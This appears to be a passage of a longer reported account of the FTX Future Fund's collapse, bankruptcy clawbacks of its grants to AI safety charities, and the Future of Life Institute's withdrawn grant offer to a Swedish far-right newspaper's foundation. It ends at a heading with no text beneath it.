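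Klee accepted that many ambitious projects would fail, but distinguished them from grifts. In his view, if a funder backed 1,000 such projects and one failed because "the ghost of Bernie Madoff" had mismanaged its finances, the funder had made a mistake. Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, stood for a hypothetical grantee. Neither Klee nor those who replied considered that the fraud might be on the funder's side.

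### November 2022: The funder fails

In early November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The fund's whole team had resigned the day before in an open letter that cited possible "deception or dishonesty", according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). They wrote that they were devastated that the fund probably could not honour many grants it had committed to.

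Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars of customers' money to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research. He denied wrongdoing, but a jury convicted him in 2023 and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Ellison, Wang and Singh, the other three people the Future Fund had named as its donors, pleaded guilty.

The collapse left some university researchers without money they had been counting on, while others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). At least 20 researchers at leading universities had each won more than $100,000, and university projects had received over $13 million in total.

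A grantee with a signed agreement but no payment could at best claim the money as one of FTX's creditors. People who had relied on future instalments had no quick way to replace them. One grantee had quit her job and moved to another country expecting the payments to continue, and then had to pay to move back.

### How a bankruptcy estate reclaims a gift

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining property forms an estate, which managers and lawyers collect and divide among the people the company owes. They can also undo some of the company's earlier payments, mostly under the law of fraudulent transfers, which can apply even if the recipient did nothing dishonest.

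US law gives the estate two ways to prove a fraudulent transfer. It can show either that the company made the payment with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent when it paid or became insolvent by paying. The federal rule covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state laws that the estate can also use often cover four. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months when FTX filed, so all its grants were recent enough to be covered.

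Gifts normally fail the test of reasonably equivalent value because the test concerns what the company got back. If FTX pays $100,000 for computers, it has less cash but owns computers that the estate can sell to repay customers. If it gives $100,000 to an AI safety charity, the public may benefit a great deal, but FTX gets nothing that the estate can sell.

Under the good-faith defence, an honest recipient can keep the money only to the extent that they gave the company something of value for it. A programmer who did $100,000 of work for FTX at a normal rate could keep their pay. A charity that spent a $100,000 grant on its own research could not rely on this defence, even if it had no reason to suspect FTX and spent every dollar on the agreed project.

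Later recipients can have a better defence. Suppose a charity uses its FTX grant to pay a researcher's salary. The researcher worked in return for the money, and can keep it if they acted in good faith and did not know that the original payment was open to challenge. The estate can still demand the full grant from the charity. Placing a foundation between FTX and a grantee would not have changed much, because the grantee would still need to have given something in return for the money.

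In 1998 Congress protected some charitable donations from such claims, but only those made by individuals. Habryka thought that extending the protection to foundations and companies would be a substantial improvement. A commenter replied that it would not have helped FTX's grantees, because the protection does not apply when the donor actually intended to defraud creditors. Congress would also have to decide how much of each company's giving to protect. A limit based on profits would have protected little here, since FTX reported large losses on its tax returns.

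A serious argument can be made for leaving charities exposed to clawbacks. All of the transfers to Habryka's organisation took place within about seven months. If the law protected gifts that recent, the owners of a failing company could give its last money to their favourite charities and leave its creditors with nothing. The same commenter pointed out that a charity has at least achieved something with the donation, while the victims got nothing from it.

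The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, so its deadline was November 2024. This limit was separate from the federal rule's two-year lookback period. Demand letters and negotiations over them did not extend the deadline, but the two sides could sign a tolling agreement, which suspends the time limit for an agreed period. A grantee might sign because the estate would otherwise have to sue immediately to preserve its claim, even though both sides would prefer to negotiate.

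The estate apparently never sought a general extension. After November 2024, a grantee was probably safe under US law if the estate had not sued and the grantee had not signed a tolling agreement. Other countries can have longer time limits. One grantee in New Zealand decided not to consider himself completely safe until a six-year limit expired, though he doubted that FTX's lawyers would hire New Zealand counsel to recover a small grant.

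### A grantee that has spent 80% of its grant

In an invented example, a small US charity receives a $100,000 grant from an FTX company in June 2022. By November it has spent $80,000 on researchers' salaries. It holds the remaining $20,000 and $25,000 from other donors.

The estate can claim the full $100,000, including the money the charity has spent. The researchers can keep their salaries because they worked for them, so the charity must find the $80,000 elsewhere. If the charity had spent $10,000 of the grant on a report that FTX had ordered for its business, and the report was worth that much, it could argue that it gave FTX value in return and so reduce the claim to $90,000.

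Suppose a charity has only $45,000, and the FTX estate has a 90% chance of winning a lawsuit against it. The lawsuit would cost the estate $30,000 and the charity $20,000. After paying its lawyers, the charity would have $25,000 left. The estate could expect to collect 90% of that, or $22,500, which is $7,500 less than its own costs. The charity could expect to end up with $2,500.

Both sides do much better if the charity returns the unspent $20,000 and the estate drops the rest of its claim. The charity keeps the $25,000 from its other donors, and the estate gains $20,000 without going to court. The estate might still sue to show other grantees that it is serious.

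The same offer is much less attractive to the estate when the grant is ten times as large. The charity then has $200,000 of its $1 million grant left, plus $250,000 from other donors. If legal costs stay the same, the estate can expect about $357,000 from a lawsuit after expenses, so it has little reason to accept $200,000. Large grantees may therefore have to give up money from other donors or raise more. The estate may not bother to sue a small grantee.

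In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, the blogger Elizabeth describes receiving two grants totalling $33,000 in the summer of 2022, mainly to find and train research analysts. By the time FTX collapsed, she had spent about 80% of the money, some on her own salary and some on researchers she was trying out. She ignored the one email she received that claimed to come from the estate because it looked like a scam. After the legal deadline had passed, she decided to return what was left and emailed the estate for months without getting a reply.

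### Returning money without a lawsuit

Grantees also disagreed about what they owed morally. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the AI safety nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would return its $1.25 million grant, which it believed belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC's choice was unusually easy because it had spent little of the money and other supporters were happy to replace it. ARC considered the question harder for groups that had already spent their grants, particularly on projects they would not otherwise have started.

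It also waited before paying, because it wasn't clear how to do so responsibly early in the bankruptcy. By 2024 it had returned the $1.25 million grant to the estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

*If you received FTX grant money you should return it*, an EA Forum post by someone outside the EA movement, took the strictest view. It argued that grantees should return all of the money because the grants were the proceeds of a crime with real victims, and it accused grantees of abandoning their ideals as soon as those ideals became expensive.

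*IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money* argued that a grant resembles payment for a service, so a researcher who has done the work, or still intends to, has earned the money. It suggested that those who could no longer do the work might keep enough to cover a month of looking for a job, then return some of the money once they were sure it would reach FTX's customers.

The comparison with payment is more convincing for individuals than for charities. A researcher who spends six months on a project gives up six months of other paid work. A commenter on Elizabeth's post contrasted this with a cancer charity that receives $500,000 from a fraudster and spends it on cancer research. The charity exists to fund such research, so it has lost little by spending the money. If it later has to repay the grant, it may be only slightly worse off than if it had refused it. This assumes the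 charity can raise the money again, but a small group without reserves might have to lay off its staff.

Elizabeth distinguished money that people had already earned or spent from money they had not. She counted taxes and the cost of moving home as spent. She did not want to put her remaining money into another project, because the fraud had been committed partly to fund projects like hers and she did not want to reward it. She could easily have found one, and the regrantor had already given permission to redirect the money. When the estate did not answer, she planned to give the money to Feeding America, which works in a field FTX had never shown much interest in. Another grantee donated an entire small grant to global health and anti-poverty charities after the deadline.

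She rejected the argument that, because the estate expected to repay about 120% of customers' claims, they no longer needed the money. The estate valued those claims at November 2022 prices. By her figures, bitcoin had since risen about sixfold, so a customer who had held bitcoin at FTX would get back only a fraction of its new value.

Grantees also had practical reasons to be careful about public promises. Commenters on the EA Forum warned that a grantee who wrote that it owed the whole grant might later need to settle for less, after subtracting what it had spent and paid in tax. The estate could then use the statement against it in court. Some of any returned money might also go to investment firms that had bought customers' claims cheaply. ARC could risk a public promise because it still had most of its grant.

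### What the estate recovered

The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. They started with the largest and worked down, bringing in a second law firm for smaller ones. An examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court reported in 2024 that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without litigation. The lawyers had concluded that recovering the smallest donations would probably cost more than it brought in.

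By its own figures, the Future Fund had made 119 grants of less than $50,000 by June 2022. These made up 45% of its grants but only about $2 million, or less than 2% of the money it had granted. The 41 largest grants, each of $500,000 or more, totaled $109 million. Many people with grants under $50,000 still received letters asking for the money back, and they could not know whether the estate would follow up.

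Effective Ventures, a pair of US and British charities that housed CEA and other EA projects, made the largest known repayment among these groups. It agreed to pay $26,786,503, equal to everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The US charity's share was about $22.5 million and the British charity's was about $4.2 million. If the examiner's $70 million included this payment, the payment was almost two-fifths of it.

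Most of the US charity's money had been intended for CEA and Longview, with about $750,000 for the LTFF. Effective Ventures said it had already secured the money for the settlement and would not use new donations or money other donors had given to specific projects. The Charity Commission, which was investigating the British charity, took no part in the negotiations but noted that the charity had followed independent legal advice.

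The estate also dropped its claim to about $2.7 million that the US charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter on Habryka's post about the settlement thought the charity probably had no workable defence for the 2022 payments but a much better one for the older money. The 2018 transfers were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it was less clear that Alameda had been insolvent at the time. The commenter also considered whether the charity had settled to protect its reputation or to avoid handing over documents, but thought the document explanation very unlikely because the estate could still demand them from the British charity.

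The estate's lawyers told the court that people who received money through the US charity might have additional defences, and that suing many of them would not be worth the cost. The commenter could not tell how seriously the lawyers took those defences, because parties often make such statements when asking a judge to approve a settlement. The settlement meant that many later recipients did not have to test those defences.

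The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. In October 2023 the estate asked the court for a subpoena to obtain information about the payments and any contracts behind them, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Such a request is a way to gather evidence, not an accusation of fraud. To judge whether a claim is worth pursuing, an estate needs to know which company paid, when, and what it received in return.

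The estate went further with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, suing over about $5 million transferred between March and October 2022. CFAR was involved because it was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor and received grants on its behalf. The complaint also named a separate Lightcone corporation that, according to Habryka, had never done anything except open a bank account with $50 in it.

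Habryka, who leads Lightcone, disputed the amount. He said about $4 million had been grants, nearly all of which Lightcone had spent on offices, LessWrong and a forum for AI alignment research by the time FTX collapsed. The remaining $1 million was a deposit FTX had paid to an escrow company, which holds money for both sides until a sale is complete. The sale went through on November 4, a week before the bankruptcy, and the escrow company could not reach anyone at FTX to return the deposit. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned this money and had tried to put the estate in touch with the company.

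Lightcone offered a settlement of about $700,000, which Habryka described as a large fraction of its assets and cash reserves. A commenter calculated that this was 17.5 cents per dollar of grants. The estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer, and Habryka said Lightcone would fight the lawsuit.

Other commenters asked why Lightcone had not returned the money voluntarily, as Effective Ventures had in effect done, and whether it had ignored the estate's messages in 2023. Habryka confirmed that it had left some unanswered. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and nearly every lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait. He later thought this advice was a mistake, and said he did not generally consider a lawyer's advice a good excuse for immoral behaviour.

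Habryka said he would probably have returned money if Lightcone had still had it. Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in debt until about the third quarter. He asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for help with repaying FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing liabilities. Lightcone therefore could not offer more, but Habryka acknowledged that having spent the money was no defence against the claim.

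Recipients outside AI safety faced similar demands. Stanford University agreed to return more than $5.5 million, most of it received for pandemic prevention and research, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* that the estate agreed in July 2025 to drop lawsuits against six political organisations over donations of about $28.75 million.

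### What grantees could have known about FTX

Grantees could not see that FTX was using its customers' deposits. Investors who put about $1.8 billion into the company had far more access and missed it too. One commenter in the discussion with Habryka suggested that charities might deserve strong protection from large clawbacks only if the corporate donor had passed a comprehensive audit. That rule would give charities a reason to ask for an audit, but FTX had audited accounts, so asking would not necessarily have exposed the fraud.

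Some grantees noticed that they could not tell who was paying them. An administrator at the University of California, Irvine, commented under the FTX Future Fund's launch announcement that the university had been unable to confirm the FTX Foundation's status as a US charity. State tax law and university policy required the university to confirm this before accepting the fund's limit on overheads. Staff at Berkeley asked for the foundation's full name, address and charitable status in the Bahamas. An administrator at Santa Cruz asked for basic details twice, months apart.

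Beckstead told another applicant that the money could come from the non-profit FTX Foundation, a board member's donor-advised fund or some other entity, depending on the circumstances. This was not necessarily improper, since large donors often use several entities. A valid tax letter would have shown only that a charity existed, not where it got its money. But a grantee who asked which entity would pay, and got the answer in writing, could at least work out whose bankruptcy might threaten the grant.

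FTX told Elizabeth that she did not have to pay tax on her grants. She later considered this the clearest evidence she had that something was wrong, but at the time she attributed it to the ordinary messiness of effective altruism. An honest organisation with poor administration can give bad tax advice, but the advice was still a reason to consult an accountant and to ask what else the foundation had failed to check.

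Any applicant could also have seen that the fund depended on four people whose wealth came largely from one young cryptocurrency business. The fund announced how much it hoped to spend but did not disclose an endowment. Even without suspecting a crime, grantees could have realised that a fall in the crypto market might stop their payments. They could have kept some money in reserve, avoided long commitments until they had been paid, and looked for a second funder.

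Such precautions are easier for some people than for others. Elizabeth was a freelancer with savings and several sources of work, so she could stop her FTX project as soon as rumours spread. A new organisation that had hired staff with its first large grant could not do the same, and someone asking for $20,000 could not reasonably pay an investigator to examine a company worth billions. Under the British principle of checking more where the risk is greater, most of the checking would have fallen to groups receiving millions, such as Effective Ventures, Lightcone and CAIS.

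## August 2022 to January 2023: The Future of Life Institute's offer to a Swedish far-right foundation

In the summer of 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) considered giving $100,000 to a new Swedish foundation. The people behind the foundation edited an online newspaper that had published articles disputing the Holocaust. Anyone could read these articles, so the foundation was easier to vet than the FTX Future Fund, whose grantees could not have discovered the fraud by reading what its donors had published.

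FLI withdrew its offer before paying anything. The offer became public in January 2023 because the applicants had submitted FLI's letter to a Swedish county authority, and reporters requested the file.

### The proposal and the signed letter

Markus Andersson founded the newspaper Nya Dagbladet ("The New Daily") in 2012. He had earlier held a leading position in the National Democrats, a now-defunct far-right party. In the summer of 2022, he and his fellow editors were setting up the Nya Dagbladet Foundation to "promote independent journalism in Sweden", and they asked FLI to fund a media project.

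FLI described the project only as directly related to its own goals. It had paid for media work before, including YouTube videos about superintelligence and nuclear war and *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons. FLI said it was open to outlets from across the political spectrum because it wanted to educate as wide a readership as possible. After its first screening, it classified Nya Dagbladet as right-of-center with an "establishment-critical slant" and noted that the newspaper seemed to be one of the few in Sweden that openly opposed stationing nuclear weapons there.

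Sweden had applied to join NATO that May, so nuclear weapons were topical. But the newspaper's position was weak evidence that it shared FLI's aims. According to Expo, a Stockholm-based anti-racist foundation and magazine, Nya Dagbladet had been pro-Russian for several years. A pro-Russian newspaper might oppose NATO weapons in Sweden without caring much about the risk of nuclear war.

The new foundation held its first meeting on August 1 in Avesta, a town in Dalarna county. Its board consisted of the newspaper's senior editors, with Andersson as chairman. The newspaper's parent company, Aeon Media, gave the foundation about $9,500 in initial capital. FLI's grant would have been more than ten times that amount.

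FLI told the applicants in August that it intended to make the grant. At their request, Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, signed a letter of intent. A reader who later quoted the letter on the EA Forum dated it September 7. Tegmark wrote that FLI "has approved a grant" of $100,000 to the foundation. The only condition he mentioned was that the foundation register first, because, he explained, US law allowed FLI to fund only non-profit organisations. He said FLI intended to transfer the money "promptly" after that.

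US law is less strict than that about whom a charity may fund, but the foundation's registration in Sweden would not have relieved FLI of its duty to make sure the money served charitable purposes.

Andersson needed the letter because a county official had questioned whether $9,500 was enough to run a foundation. In early September he told the county that an American foundation had approved $100,000, and he submitted the letter as evidence, which placed it in a public file. The county replied that it could not consider money that had not yet been granted, and told the applicants to revise their foundation's stated purpose instead.

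### What Nya Dagbladet had published

Expo described Nya Dagbladet as "pro-Nazi" and gave examples from the newspaper. On January 27, 2020, International Holocaust Remembrance Day, Andersson published an editorial disputing the established history of the Holocaust. He accused Jews of falsely alleging mass murder and claimed that the figure of six million victims had no basis in reality.

Before Sweden's general election in September 2022, another editor, Per Nordin, urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi organisation. He preferred it to a rival white supremacist party, which he criticised for not intending to abolish "the influence of the Jewish lobby".

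Nya Dagbladet also endorsed ethnopluralism, a far-right doctrine that ethnic groups should live in separate territories. It published claims that immigrants were replacing the native population, that Muslims were trying to conquer Europe, and that conspiracies were behind the COVID-19 pandemic. In September 2022 the newspaper based an article on a forged report that it attributed to the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. The Russian embassy in Sweden shared the article.

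The forged report and Nordin's endorsement may have appeared too late for FLI's first screening, but Andersson's editorial had been published more than two years earlier.

Whether FLI would have found this depends on how it searched. After the case became public, several EA Forum readers visited the newspaper's front page. One compared it to a milder version of Breitbart News, a right-wing American site. Others saw a lot of material about vaccines, crime, immigration and Ukraine, but no Holocaust denial. Judging by the front page alone, FLI's classification was too generous but understandable.

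Readers who looked a little further soon found much worse material. The site had a page collecting its articles about the Holocaust, including Andersson's editorial, and people who knew no Swedish could read them with machine translation. One commenter thought half an hour of searching would have revealed at least some of the extremism. Oliver Habryka had suggested spending at least five hours vetting an unknown applicant.

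A search for what others had written about Nya Dagbladet would also have helped. The Swedish daily Dagens Nyheter had reported that officials at the press authority felt threatened after Nya Dagbladet published their names and pictures. Expo had covered Nya Dagbladet's role in protests against pandemic restrictions. Some of the coverage was in English. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, had mentioned the newspaper in a 2019 report on white supremacists' international ties. In September 2022, while the offer was still open, the fact-checking organisation Logically exposed the forged RAND report and quoted an Expo researcher who linked the newspaper to Holocaust denial.

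Language should not have been a serious obstacle in any case, since Tegmark is Swedish.

The Future of Life Institute gave two main reasons for missing all this. One was that Nya Dagbladet played down its extremism, which FLI said was not evident from the website or the proposal. This is partly convincing. According to Lingua Sinica's profile *Nya Dagbladet*, the newspaper described itself as "humanist and ethnopluralist". Someone who didn't know the word "ethnopluralist" could take it for a commitment to diversity. It means roughly the opposite, which FLI could have learned in a minute by looking it up.

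FLI's other reason was that people now use extreme political labels so casually that many accusations prove unfounded when examined. This would explain why someone discounted a warning, but not why FLI was unaware of one. FLI did not say whether anyone there had seen the newspaper called extremist before Tegmark signed the letter. A funder can reasonably distrust such labels, but anyone who had seen the accusation should have read the articles behind it, including Andersson's editorial.

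### Registration in October and withdrawal in November

The county registered the foundation on October 20, 2022, which met the only condition in Tegmark's letter. By FLI's account, it was still doing due diligence and discovered facts that "blindsided" it, including the newspaper's endorsement of ethnopluralism. In November, FLI told the foundation that it would not make the grant.

The November date matters because Expo contacted FLI in mid-December. If FLI had dropped the grant only after a reporter called, its claim that due diligence worked would be false. All the direct evidence for the November date comes from FLI, first through its lawyers and then from Tegmark and its public statement. One EA Forum commenter asked FLI to let an independent third party verify the date. Another, in the discussion *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, pointed out that readers had seen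 no evidence that FLI sent a rejection at all.

Andersson, who could have confirmed or contradicted the date, told Expo's reporters they could "go to hell" and declined to comment to VICE World News.

FLI's claim that it changed its mind in November is plausible, but nobody outside the two organisations appears to have confirmed it. Tegmark had promised to transfer the money promptly after registration, but eight weeks later FLI had still not paid. A change of mind in November would explain the delay, although slow paperwork could too. FLI also had lawyers put the claim in writing, at the risk that Andersson would publish an email disproving it.

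### Expo's questions and the lawyers' letter

Expo emailed Tegmark to ask why FLI had decided to finance Nya Dagbladet. He asked where Expo had got "this incorrect information" and wrote that FLI had not approved grants to any person or organisation in Scandinavia. When Expo sent him the letter with his signature, he stopped replying.

This denial is hard to reconcile with a letter in which Tegmark had confirmed that FLI "has approved a grant". The most charitable reading is that he meant FLI had no approved grant in Scandinavia at that moment, because it had withdrawn the only offer. That answer would still have been misleading, because Expo was asking about the decision to make the offer. He could have said in a sentence that FLI had offered the money and then withdrawn the offer.

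FLI later said that Expo first contacted it on December 15, the day Tegmark's mother died. Her death may explain a careless reply and the silence that followed, and it makes a deliberate attempt to mislead less likely.

Expo next wrote to FLI's board and grants team. Anthony Aguirre, a board member, confirmed that FLI had not paid the foundation and did not plan to. He attributed Tegmark's silence to personal circumstances, but answered none of the questions about the letter of intent. Expo dated his reply December 18. FLI later said it had given the same assurance on December 15, and did not mention Tegmark's denial.

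On December 23, the law firm Dentons wrote to Expo on FLI's behalf. The lawyers repeated that FLI had not paid the foundation and would not. They said FLI and its board had decided not to after detailed due diligence and before Expo's first inquiry, and that "any implication to the contrary would be false". On December 28, they told Expo they were considering its questions and would respond in due course. Expo reported hearing nothing more from them.

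FLI explained that few of its leaders were available because its treasurer was on maternity leave and its secretary was travelling for two weeks. It could still have had the lawyers include the essential facts. Their letter gave the date of the decision, which helped FLI, but not the reason for the original offer or what due diligence had found. One forum commenter thought the warning about false implications sounded vaguely threatening, like an allusion to a defamation claim. The letter would have done little to reassure someone trying to find out whether FLI sympathised with the newspaper.

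### Expo's article and the first public statement

Expo published its article on January 13, 2023, after its reporters obtained the letter through a public records request. The request was unusually important because FLI had paid nothing, so the grant would not have appeared in any list of its grantees. If the applicants had not needed to satisfy the county, FLI could have withdrawn the offer and outsiders would probably never have heard about it. The number of known cases like this one is therefore a poor measure of how often funders make similar mistakes.

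The headline emphasised Elon Musk, an external adviser to FLI who had given it $10 million in 2015 and $4 million in 2021. FLI called the headline clickbait, and Tegmark told VICE World News that Musk played no part in grant decisions and that none of his money would have gone to Nya Dagbladet. Neither Expo nor VICE reported evidence that Musk knew about the offer, so he had little to do with the central question of how FLI chose its grantees.

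About 42 hours after the article appeared, Tegmark posted FLI's first public statement on the EA Forum. He said that FLI had rejected the proposal before any journalist asked about it, because of what its due diligence had uncovered. He did not explain what FLI had found or why it had liked the proposal. Much of the statement criticised Expo, and he wrote that FLI "makes no apologies" for engaging with people across the political spectrum. The statement ended by condemning racism and bigotry in general but did not condemn the newspaper.

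Tegmark also disputed the label "pro-Nazi", arguing that Sweden's former centre-left government had apparently disagreed with it. He wrote that the government had certified the foundation as charitable and given Nya Dagbladet $30,000 in 2021, "exactly $30,000 more" than FLI had given.

Neither fact supports his conclusion. The county had questioned the foundation's finances and stated purpose before registering it, and registration did not mean the county endorsed its editors' views. Expo had reported the $30,000 in subsidies, but it had also reported that the press authority refused the newspaper's application the year before.

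Swedish press support is also not meant to reward a newspaper's opinions. *Utvärdering av krisstöd till nyhetsmedier* (2021), by the Swedish media authority Mediemyndigheten, classed the operating subsidy, the largest regular form of support, as an entitlement for newspapers that meet the rules. Expo did not specify which grants Nya Dagbladet received, so they may have been of another kind. But a Swedish forum user wrote that the system is designed to be politically impartial, and that Swedes sometimes debate whether anti-democratic publications should be eligible.

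A forum critic later called this passage misleading because, by its own account, FLI had known since November that the newspaper endorsed ethnopluralism. In FLI's defence, the statement disputed only the label "pro-Nazi", and people can support ethnic separation without being Nazis. But Expo's article had given good evidence for the label by quoting an editor who recommended a neo-Nazi organisation to voters. FLI had no need to defend the newspaper's reputation after deciding not to fund it.

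On January 16, Tegmark added a paragraph that called Nazi, neo-Nazi and pro-Nazi groups despicable. He also expressed regret that FLI had not understood the applicants' history sooner.

People also began arguing about the forum's own conduct. Six hours after Expo's article, Shakeel Hashim, then head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), posted a comment, stressing that he was speaking for himself. He called the allegation "absolutely horrifying" if true and said he did not understand why FLI had not fully explained what had happened. Others soon suspected a sinister motive for its silence. Rob Bensinger, who worked in communications at an AI safety nonprofit, compiled a timeline in *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy* and argued that it was absurd to expect a careful statement within hours. Hashim agreed that he had been too hasty and apologised.

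Some readers thought Bensinger's timeline started too late, because FLI had known about the newspaper since November and about Expo's interest since December 15, which gave it weeks to prepare. Bensinger answered that many press inquiries never lead to an article, and that an organisation often does better to wait and see what the reporter publishes. But Expo had FLI's signed letter, so FLI should have expected a story, even if waiting may be good advice for most inquiries. It could at least have prepared a condemnation of the newspaper and a short account of its mistake.

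Another commenter worried that other funders who had watched the argument might avoid unfamiliar applicants and unusual ideas because any misstep could bring the same reaction, even if some of those projects would have saved lives.

### The seven steps

On January 18, the Future of Life Institute published a fuller statement in which it answered eight questions and described its grantmaking as a seven-step process.

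| Step | What happened to the Swedish proposal, by FLI's account |
|---|---|
| 1. Receive a proposal | The foundation applied for money for a media project |
| 2. Evaluate and vet it | FLI classified the newspaper as right-of-center |
| 3. Decide that it intends to make a grant | FLI decided in favour |
| 4. Tell the applicant | FLI did so in August, and supplied a letter at the applicants' request |
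| 5. Carry out further due diligence | FLI found the extremist material and rejected the proposal in November |
| 6. Send a binding grant agreement | Not reached |
| 7. Pay the grant | Not reached |

FLI concluded that its vetting had been insufficient but its due diligence had succeeded.

FLI's sequence resembles the one many other funders use, and its due diligence prevented a payment. But in *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, a CEA employee doubted that due diligence normally involves judging whether a grant is a good idea. She expected it to cover formalities, such as whether the applicants were who they claimed to be and whether FLI could legally pay them. If FLI often named an amount and then changed its mind, applicants who had made plans around the money would have trouble. She said she would be less worried if FLI regularly rejected proposals at this stage.

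Her point could be checked against the number of proposals FLI rejects after telling applicants that it intends to fund them, but FLI did not give that number. Several rejections a year would mean that step 5 is a real second assessment, but if Nya Dagbladet's proposal was the only one rejected, somebody may have just noticed a disturbing word while doing paperwork.

Another forum user compared the case to Open Philanthropy recommending $100,000 for Infowars, an American conspiracy website, and changing its mind during the final checks. The user argued that it would be good that the checks had worked, but people would still want to know how Infowars had got that far. FLI partly accepted this criticism when it admitted that its due diligence had worked "not as early as it should have". If FLI had read the newspaper before August, it would have sent an ordinary rejection, and Andersson would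 have had no letter to file.

### "Approved", "rejected" and "revoked"

FLI's description of the process does not match Tegmark's letter. He confirmed that FLI had approved the grant, gave registration as the only remaining obstacle, and did not mention due diligence or a grant agreement. Critics on the EA Forum concluded that FLI had misled either the county in September or the public in January.

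Others thought this was too harsh. One said that his local EA group had received a similar letter, with news that a funder had approved its grant, followed by a request to complete due diligence forms. He suggested that experienced applicants know approval does not guarantee payment. Another commenter guessed that FLI had chosen firm wording to help the applicants through a bureaucratic process, and had explained the remaining steps separately. A critic replied that job offers conditional on a background check usually mention the check, and that a firmly worded letter was especially harmful if it helped an extremist group appear respectable.

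The same critic argued that FLI avoided paying only by luck, because it would have sent the money instead of a letter if the foundation had already been registered in August. This is less likely given that FLI did not pay in the weeks after October 20, which suggests that it had further steps to complete, as it later maintained. This does not prove that FLI would have examined the newspaper's politics in any case.

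The letter still made the grant seem more settled than it was. Andersson wanted to use it to persuade a county official, who could not be expected to know FLI's internal procedures. The letter could also have strengthened the applicants' case in court if they had spent money because of it. FLI could have avoided both problems by adding that the grant depended on due diligence and a signed agreement. One forum commenter proposed that funders include such a sentence in every letter of intent.

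Before FLI had answered in detail, that commenter had argued that at least one of three explanations must be true:

- FLI had approved a six-figure grant without looking at what the applicants did.
- FLI had known about their extremist views and approved the grant anyway.
- FLI had made a misleading statement about its approval, although it should have known that other people would rely on it.

In its later account, FLI comes close to admitting that it had not investigated the foundation properly, though it had done some screening. The account also implies that the letter was misleading, because Tegmark called the grant approved before FLI had done its due diligence. Neither Expo nor VICE reported evidence that FLI knew about the newspaper's extremism when it made the offer. After reading FLI's full statement, one of its early critics on the forum concluded that FLI had not known.

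In a smaller dispute over wording, FLI objected on January 19 to VICE World News's report that it had revoked a grant agreement. Expo had used the word more accurately, in a photo caption that described the decision to grant the money as "later revoked". The caption survives in a repost, dokmz's *Elon Musk-funded nonprofit run by MIT professor offered to finance Swedish pro-nazi* (2023). Its wording is fairer than FLI's "rejected", provided readers don't take it to mean that a contract existed or that the foundation had to return money.

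### Tegmark's brother

The only connection Expo found between Tegmark and Nya Dagbladet was his brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, who had written for the newspaper repeatedly over several years. Shapiro also ran a podcast, Folkets radio ("The People's Radio"), whose episodes the newspaper presented as "radio reports". Expo accused the podcast of promoting conspiracy theories. Tegmark had appeared on it as a guest, and a forum user who listened to the episode heard about ten minutes of familiar arguments about AI risk.

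VICE World News reported that Tegmark had also recommended the podcast on Twitter, describing it as fun and open to views that neither he nor his brother necessarily shared.

FLI denied that nepotism played any part. It said that Shapiro had published some articles in the newspaper without pay and never expected to be paid. The proposal included no money for him, and his podcast carried no advertisements, so extra listeners would not have earned him anything. FLI added that he was shocked by the revelations of extremism and planned no further association with the newspaper.

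This is a good reply to the suggestion that the grant would have enriched Shapiro, but he could have had a non-financial interest in it, because it would have supported people who published his articles and promoted his podcast. FLI did not say in its statement how the applicants had found it, whether Shapiro had introduced them, or whether Tegmark had stayed out of the decision. Tegmark was one of three people on FLI's grants team and signed the letter. Shapiro told Expo that he was happy to discuss his journalism but had "no comment" on whether he had been involved in contacts between the newspaper and FLI.

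Neither Expo nor VICE reported evidence that he had requested or arranged the grant. His refusal to comment doesn't prove that he did, since people have many reasons not to discuss a relative's scandal with a reporter.

The connection also raised doubts about what FLI had known. One forum commenter found it hard to believe that Tegmark was unaware of the newspaper's racism when his brother wrote for it. Tegmark replied that his brother had never worked there or been paid, but this did not address whether Tegmark had known about the racism. Others thought it plausible that the brothers had not known, since Shapiro might have contributed to the newspaper without reading its worst articles, or might have assured Tegmark that it was merely critical of the establishment.

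If so, the family tie might have made FLI less careful without anyone meaning to do Shapiro a favour. An applicant seems more familiar when a relative has dealt with them, and funders in this field had long relied on personal connections instead of research. This is only a guess about how FLI decided. If Tegmark had declared the tie and left the assessment to a colleague, there would have been less reason to suspect him, and the colleague might have read the newspaper with fewer assumptions.

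A commenter also pointed out that Tegmark was married to FLI's treasurer and that the couple held two of the five board seats, both of which FLI disclosed in its tax filings. The commenter thought no charity that asks the public for donations should have such an arrangement. It can make a board less likely to challenge its president, although FLI's lawyers said the board had taken part in the decision not to fund the foundation.

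### The promised reforms

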